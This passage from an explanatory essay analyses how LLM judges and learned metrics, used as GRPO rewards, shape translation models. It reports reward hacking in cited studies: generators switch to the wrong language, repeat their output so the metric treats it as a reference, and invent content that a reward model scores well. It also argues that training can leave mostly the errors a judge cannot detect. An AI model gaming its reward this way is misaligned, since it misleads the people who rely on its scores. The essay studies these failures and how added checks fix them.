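Separating the two requires cultural and ordinary material in the same language. *PARIKSHA* has both, so its single-answer scores are the best evidence here that judges have more trouble with cultural questions. But it has only ten cultural questions per language, and none of its published κ values separate mistakes about customs from mistakes in grammar.

*Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* makes a similar comparison for models that answer questions. In the same three minority languages, the models scored 11.4 to 13.9 points lower on tasks about the minority's own knowledge than on tasks translated from high-resource languages. Poor command of the language would lower both scores, so it can't easily explain the difference unless the minority tasks also used harder language. The paper reports that its two judges varied more on difficult cases of this kind, although they ranked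 the models identically. Its figures for agreement between the judges and human experts combine both kinds of task, so they don't show whether the judges also did worse on the minority's own knowledge.

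## What reinforcement learning does with a judge's errors

A person who reads a judge's scores can ignore one that looks wrong. In reinforcement learning, nobody reads most of the scores, and each one changes what the generator is likely to write. Whether an allusion the judge missed becomes more common depends on how the training algorithm uses scores to update the generator.

### Four versions of one line

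A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Once the scorer has rewarded a group of candidates, often eight or sixteen translations of the same sentence, the algorithm calculates an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the candidate in that context, and a negative one lowers it. To keep the changes small, the algorithm gives no further benefit once a token's probability has changed by a set fraction, such as 20 per cent, in one update. It also penalises the generator for moving too far from its starting model.

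Suppose a generator produces four English versions of Li Bai's line about the willow tune. The first judge below misses the allusion and gives the smoothest version the highest score. The second gives the same scores, except that it marks down any version that loses the tune. All the scores are invented.

| Translation | Judge that misses the tune | Advantage | Judge that knows the tune | Advantage |
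|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tonight, through the music, I hear a willow snap" | 92 | +1.4 | 52 | −1.5 |
| "Tonight the flute plays the willow-breaking song" | 80 | +0.2 | 80 | +1.1 |
| "Tonight, in the tune, I hear 'Breaking the Willow'" | 76 | −0.2 | 76 | +0.7 |
| "This night tune inside hear fold willow" | 64 | −1.4 | 64 | −0.4 |

The first judge's scores have a mean of 78 and a standard deviation of 10. The third translation, which gives the tune its title, scores 76, which is below the mean, so training makes it less likely. Correcting a single score changes all four advantages and makes the third translation's advantage clearly positive.

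GRPO gives the same advantage to every token in a candidate. The first judge may have scored the snapped-willow version higher only because of its rhythm, but the update also makes "a willow snap" more probable. When the generator is next given the line, more of its candidates will probably contain the mistake.

This happens only because the version with the mistake scored higher. If a judge ignored the allusion, and the versions with and without the tune were equally smooth, their advantages would be equal on average and training would favour neither. A judge with a literality bias is more harmful because it consistently scores the worse version higher, which trains the generator to avoid idioms.

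### Constant bonuses and tiny differences

The generous scoring that Zhou and colleagues found in some languages often does no harm in GRPO. If a judge adds 10 points to every response in Hindi, the group mean also rises by 10 and the advantages stay the same.

The bonus matters when candidates can be in different languages. Suppose a user asks for Swahili, and the generator writes three equally good Swahili translations and one in Hindi. The judge gives the Swahili versions 70 and the Hindi one 80. The Hindi version has an advantage of +1.73, and each Swahili version has −0.58. A bonus of one point would produce the same advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the bonus.

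Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies noise. If four candidates score 79, 80, 80 and 81, the best and worst have advantages of +1.41 and −1.41, about the same as the smooth and the broken versions of the willow line. When the judge can't detect the real differences between candidates, random variation in its scores still produces full-size updates. These random updates make learning less efficient but mostly cancel out over many groups, while updates from a small but consistent preference don't cancel out.

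If all the candidates get the same score, there is no difference to magnify. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that every advantage is zero when all or none of the candidates succeed. A judge with a coarse scale may therefore do less damage than one that gives one candidate 79 and another 81 for no good reason. Some later variants of GRPO leave out the division by the standard deviation.

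### A metric that rewarded the wrong language

In one experiment, a generator did learn to switch languages. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve translation into low-resource languages without existing translations to learn from. They took 254,000 news sentences covering 1,016 language directions and used MetricX-24-Hybrid-XXL, the largest version of MetricX-24, as the reward. Its scores run from −25 (worst) to 0 (best).

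Liu and colleagues found that the metric gave good scores to several kinds of bad output, which they call holes. These are its scores for three of their examples:

| Sentence and requested direction | Translation into the wrong language | Paraphrase in the source language | Right language, with added content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety in gymnastics, English to Chinese | −2.36 (Korean) | −3.08 | −2.05 |
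| A doorbell company, English to Chinese | −3.59 (Japanese) | −0.66 | −3.70 |
| Obeying one's boss, French to German | −0.35 (Italian) | −0.37 | −0.29 |

The examples don't include the metric's scores for correct translations, so they show that the metric penalises these errors very little, but not that it prefers them. The training run is stronger evidence. LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a translation model that supports over 100 languages, used the wrong language in 7.67 per cent of its outputs before training and in 92.43 per cent after training with MetricX alone.

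A fairly rare mistake can spread this way because GRPO draws several candidates at a time. If each candidate independently had a 7.67 per cent chance of being in the wrong language, 47 per cent of groups of eight would contain at least one such candidate. In practice, the mistakes were probably concentrated in languages the model wrote badly, where a fluent sentence in another language could easily score higher than clumsy sentences in the right one. Each time this happens, the next group becomes more likely to contain the same mistake.

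The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 learned to score well by writing its translation twice, with a label in between. It did this in every case, while the 8-billion-parameter models never did. MetricX can also score a translation against a reference, and Liu and colleagues think it treated the second copy as the reference, which the first copy matched.

The same version of MetricX preferred the idiomatic translation in all nine languages in the paired test by Marmonier and colleagues. They also mention that its developers had trained it on synthetic examples of failures missing from the usual data, such as fluent but unrelated translations. Neither fact made it safe to optimise against, because a fixed test contains only the errors its designers thought of. One pass through the 254,000 training sentences with eight candidates each produces about two million outputs, and GRPO reinforces whatever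 scores well among them.

### Adding checks to the reward

Liu and colleagues closed the holes with two additional checks. The resulting method, WALAR, first runs a language-identification tool and gives any output in the wrong language the minimum reward of −25. For the rest, it adds a score for word alignment:

reward = MetricX score + 20 × alignment F1

An embedding model, which represents words as vectors, pairs each source word with output words of similar meaning. Precision is the number of pairs divided by the length of the output, so invented content lowers it. Recall is the number of pairs divided by the length of the source, so omissions lower it. Source words copied untranslated into the output would match perfectly, so another tool first masks any passages of the output that are in the wrong language.

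LLaMAX was trained with three versions of the reward to see what each part contributed. The last two columns show results for translation from seven languages. spBLEU counts the word pieces a translation shares with a reference. Here, xCOMET also uses a reference and scores outputs in the wrong language as zero.

| Reward used in training | Wrong language (%) | Average length (tokens) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
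|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.67 | 83.0 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX only | 92.43 | 40.0 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96 | 79.1 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| WALAR | 4.44 | 65.2 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

The references averaged 62.0 tokens, so WALAR came closest to the right length. The 40 tokens in the second row are harder to interpret, because most of these outputs were in the wrong language and the same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others. The version with only a language check is described as over-translating, but its outputs were slightly shorter than the original model's. It seems to have kept wordiness from the original model that the alignment score later removed.

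Liu and colleagues state that WALAR did best on both metrics, but the version without word alignment scored slightly higher on xCOMET. If the padding was as bad as spBLEU suggests, it had little effect on the xCOMET score. Someone using xCOMET alone would have picked the wordier model.

Human ratings are therefore especially important. Native speakers compared WALAR's translations with those of the original LLaMAX without knowing which was which. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred WALAR's in 42 per cent of cases and the original's in 24 per cent, and rated the two equal in 34 per cent. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51, 10 and 39 per cent. The improvement looks real, at least for these two directions. But the comparison doesn't show how much word alignment contributed, because nobody rated the version with only the language check. Nobody rated idioms separately either.

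### Whether word alignment discourages idioms

A good translation of an idiom often has no words that match the words in the source. WALAR's alignment score might therefore penalise it, though Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

Take the sentence "He will finally pay you back when pigs fly" from Marmonier and colleagues. Its literal French translation has eight words, and the idiomatic one, with hens that have teeth, has ten. Pairing words by hand gives seven pairs for the literal version, including pigs and flying, and five for the idiomatic one:

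literal: F1 = 2 × 7 / (9 + 8) = 0.82, worth 16.5 points

idiomatic: F1 = 2 × 5 / (9 + 10) = 0.53, worth 10.5 points

To make up the difference, the idiomatic translation, with the hens, would need a MetricX error score more than 5.9 points lower than the literal one's. In the French part of the paired test, the average error score for idiomatic translations was 0.76 times the average for literal ones. At that ratio, the literal version would have to score more than 24.7 error points, close to the maximum of 25, for the idiomatic one to come out ahead. The combined reward could therefore favour literal translation even though MetricX alone does not.

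The real effect is probably smaller. The embedding model might pair pigs with hens, since they play the same part in the sentence. News sentences are usually longer, and adding twenty words that all align would reduce the gap to about 2 points. However, *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* reports that embedding-based similarity measures correlate well with people's judgements of which of two French translations is more literal, so a reward based on similar measures probably encourages some literalness.

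A lower weight on alignment might have avoided most of the problem. When Liu and colleagues raised the weight from 0 to 5, average spBLEU rose from 12.9 to 18.3. Raising it from 5 to 20 added only 1.4 points, while xCOMET fell from 74.0 to 72.5. They chose 20 because spBLEU is a fixed rule and harder to exploit than a neural metric. With a weight of 5, the translation with the hens would lose only about 1.5 points for poor alignment, and the MetricX score could offset that if the literal version had a little over 6 error points.

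### Updating the reward model

Another approach is to retrain the scorer as the generator changes. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to Chinese subtitles from online videos, which are colloquial and often need free translation. GPT-4o supplied the "strong" translations and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 the "weak" ones. A 72-billion-parameter reward model learned to tell them apart with 99.5 per cent accuracy.

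This model then served as the reward for training the generator, the smaller Qwen. The reward rose steadily and the translations stayed a normal length, but the result was worse than training the same generator to imitate GPT-4o's translations. The generator had begun to add things that weren't in the source. As judged separately by GPT-4o, the gap between the strong translations and the generator's first shrank and then widened.

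The near-perfect accuracy was misleading because the reward model had only ever seen the original Qwen's mistakes. As training changed the generator, it made new ones. Li, Yu and colleagues therefore retrained the reward model after each round, using the generator's latest outputs as the weak translations and mixing in some older ones. These are the results on subtitles, where GPT-4o's score is an average over accuracy, completeness, coherence and style:

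| Generator | GPT-4o's score | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 3.13 | 64.0 |
| Trained to imitate GPT-4o | 3.46 | 65.9 |
| First round, initial reward model | 3.26 | 65.2 |
| Second round, updated reward model | 3.68 | 66.3 |
| Third round, updated again | 3.53 | 66.5 |

The first update to the reward model helped a lot. After the second, the score from GPT-4o fell while the score from CometKiwi kept rising, so anyone checking only CometKiwi would have missed the decline. Retraining the reward model evidently doesn't guarantee steady improvement.

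The researchers attribute the decline to the very large range of possible translations and suggest adding a second signal, a prediction of each translation's BLEU score. On news translation, BLEU rose from round to round with this signal, whereas it had fallen without it. But they didn't publish a subtitle run that used the predicted score, so it may not fix the decline on subtitles.

For allusions, the strong translator, GPT-4o, limits the method. An updated reward model learns to penalise whatever distinguishes the generator's translations from GPT-4o's. If both turn the willow tune into a snapped willow, the reward model won't learn to penalise the error, however many times it is updated. GPT-4o was also the main evaluator of the subtitles, so it would probably miss the lost allusion there too.

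### Judges checked against one another

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Literary Translation*, trained models on English sentences containing metaphors and similes from about 400 literary works. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3 translated each sentence into Chinese, revised the translation over several rounds and scored every version. The researchers used those scores to make about 180,000 pairs of better and worse translations, then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on them. The reward model is in effect a smaller copy of a language-model judge. In 72.5 per cent of pairs it hadn't seen, it chose the version that Qwen had scored higher.

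The generator first learned from the best translations and then trained with GRPO, using 16 candidates per sentence. These are its average scores out of 100 from Claude Opus 4.5:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating the best translations | 65.74 |
| Then GRPO with the reward model only | 64.48 |
| Then GRPO with BLEU only | 65.49 |
| Then GRPO with the reward model and BLEU | 67.25 |

By Claude's estimate, training on the reward model alone made the translations slightly worse. Training on the reward model and BLEU together improved them by 1.51 points, although BLEU alone didn't help. Li, Yu and colleagues got a similar benefit from predicted BLEU on news. The differences are small. Repeating Claude's scoring three times gave nearly identical averages, but this doesn't show how much the differences would vary if someone repeated the training.

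No human rated the translations. Lin and colleagues say that people with the necessary languages and literary expertise are scarce and expensive, so they checked Claude Opus against three other models instead. Each judge ranked six translation systems, and any two judges agreed, on average, on 88.9 per cent of the pairwise comparisons between systems.

One of the other judges was the same Qwen model that had written and scored the training data. Qwen and DeepSeek V3.1 both ranked the 14-billion-parameter version of the new system first, while the two Claude models preferred Kimi K2. DeepSeek scored a system called DeepTrans above Kimi, by 88.1 to 87.2, but Claude Opus scored it more than ten points below Kimi. Lin and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3 as an example of the judges whose scores served as the reward for systems like DeepTrans. That might explain the high score DeepSeek gave DeepTrans,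 but DeepSeek scored its top four systems, including DeepTrans and Kimi, within 1.4 points of each other, so their order isn't much evidence.

### Why agreement can't reveal a shared blind spot

Agreement between judges depends only on what affects their scores. Suppose that each judge's score is the sum of the visible quality of a translation, with a variance of 1, and its own random noise, with a variance of 0.5. Two judges then have a correlation of

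1 / 1.5 = 0.67

Now suppose that an expert reader gives no noisy scores but also takes account of allusions, which the judges all miss. If allusions are unrelated to visible quality and contribute a variance of *a* to the expert's scores, each judge's correlation with the expert is

1 / √(1.5 × (1 + *a*))

This is 0.82 if the texts contain no allusions (*a* = 0) and 0.58 if allusions matter as much as everything else (*a* = 1). The correlation between the judges is 0.67 in both cases, because its formula doesn't include *a*.

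A shared bias is worse, because anyone relying on agreement between the judges would conclude that they had improved. If all the judges also favour literal wording, and this adds another 1 to the variance of their scores, the correlation between them rises to 2/2.5 = 0.80. But their correlation with the expert, who doesn't care about literal wording, falls from 0.58 to 0.45.

Lin and colleagues argue that their judges agree with one another on individual translations (Kendall's τ of 0.36 to 0.62) at least as much as GPT-4 has been reported to agree with people. But agreement among judges doesn't show that they would agree with people, because judges from different companies may well share blind spots. They learn from much of the same text and sometimes from each other's outputs.

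When one model fills several roles, it almost certainly has the same blind spots in each. In *Translate-R1*, Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to decide when to call a translation tool, in 22 languages. A larger Qwen model provided the translations and also scored the translation and summarisation tasks. If it missed an allusion when translating, it would probably miss it when judging too.

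The same researchers consider direct judging unreliable in low-resource languages, so they check their training data by translating it back into English and asking a judge whether the meaning has changed. This catches many errors, but a literal translation of an idiom can pass easily. If "once in a blue moon" is translated literally into Italian, a literal translation back restores the English phrase. The correct Italian idiom, which refers to the death of a pope, might come back as something different.

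### Training runs that measured idioms

At least one reinforcement-learning study, *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), did measure how well idioms were translated. It used GRPO to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to translate sentences containing idioms and to decide when to look an idiom up. Half of the quality score in the reward came from COMET and half from a judge that rated the idiom's translation on a five-level scale.

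On translations from Chinese into English, the average idiom score, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.640 before the reinforcement learning to 0.731 afterwards. A second prompt with three levels, which wasn't part of the reward, allows a comparison with other methods:

| Training | BLEU | Idiom score, three levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 0.668 |
| Imitating references, always looks idioms up | 25.0 | 0.643 |
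| Reinforcement learning, never looks idioms up | 24.4 | 0.693 |
| Reinforcement learning, always looks idioms up | 22.5 | 0.686 |
| Reinforcement learning, decides when to look | 24.6 | 0.728 |

Imitating reference translations raised BLEU but lowered the idiom score slightly. Reinforcement learning raised both, even without a dictionary. Training a generator on scores from a judge prompted to assess idioms can therefore apparently improve how it translates them.

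The evaluation still relies mostly on language models. Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek 3.2 also ranked the final system first at translating idioms from English into Chinese, but they could miss the same errors as the original judge. Twenty native Chinese speakers checked 32 translated examples and gave the final system an average penalty of 1.94, compared with 3.56 for the system trained to imitate references. Only 16 of the examples came from the idiom collection, and the study doesn't report their results separately.

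One example shows that the idiom judge was fairly lenient. A newspaper had described an actress's small role as 引人注目 ("eye-catching" or "notable"), and a version of the system without a dictionary translated this as "attractive". Li, Liu and colleagues call the translation inappropriate, but the judge gave it 4 out of 5. (The same sentence also replaced Woody Allen with Liv Ullmann, though an idiom score isn't meant to catch that.)

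These scores compare finished models, so they don't show how well the models handled idioms at each stage of training. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) tracked this, but for an older model, LLaMA-65b, as it learned from human translations. COMET scores peaked within the first few checkpoints and then levelled off or fell, while two measures designed for idioms stayed stable or improved. One of these measures uses lists of words that would indicate an overly literal translation. No published reinforcement-learning run seems to have tracked allusions in this way.

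### From wrong languages to lost allusions

The training runs show that generators learn to produce gross errors when a trained metric or reward model gives those errors high scores. People can easily recognise invented content and text in the wrong language, which is partly why researchers found these errors. The claim that a language-model judge would train a generator to lose allusions is an inference from these runs and from tests of judges on fixed texts.

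For that to happen, the generator must sometimes preserve the allusion. If it does so in only 1 per cent of its candidates, about 8 per cent of groups of eight will contain one that does, and in the other groups there is no such difference for GRPO to act on. Training can have little effect, good or bad, on how the generator handles an allusion it almost always misses.

The judge must also consistently give higher scores to the versions that lose the allusion. The older quality-estimation metrics and small judges in the paired tests do something like this with idioms, so using them as rewards would probably make translations more literal. Sonnet 5.5, a stronger judge, seldom penalised the loss of the cognac allusion in "five stars is best", but nobody has shown that it prefers translations without the allusion. With a judge like that, training might do nothing to preserve allusions, but remove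 them only where leaving them out makes a line smoother.

Even if a judge never reacts to allusions, training against it can leave a generator whose remaining errors are mostly ones the judge can't detect. Suppose a generator makes 20 errors per 100 lines that the judge can detect and 10 that it can't. Training reduces the detectable errors to 4 and leaves the others at 10. The judge's error count falls by 80 per cent, while the true number of errors falls by just over half, from 30 to 14. The judge now misses 71 per cent of the errors, up from 33 per cent.

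The generator can appear to hide its mistakes without any intention to deceive, because training removed only the errors that lowered the reward. Li, Yu and colleagues write that their model invents content "to cheat" the reward model, but GRPO would produce the same behaviour if some early candidates happened to contain invented content and scored well. Likewise, the Qwen model that supplied its own reference had only half a billion parameters and didn't need to understand how MetricX works. Repeating the translation once by accident and getting a high score would have been enough to start the behaviour.
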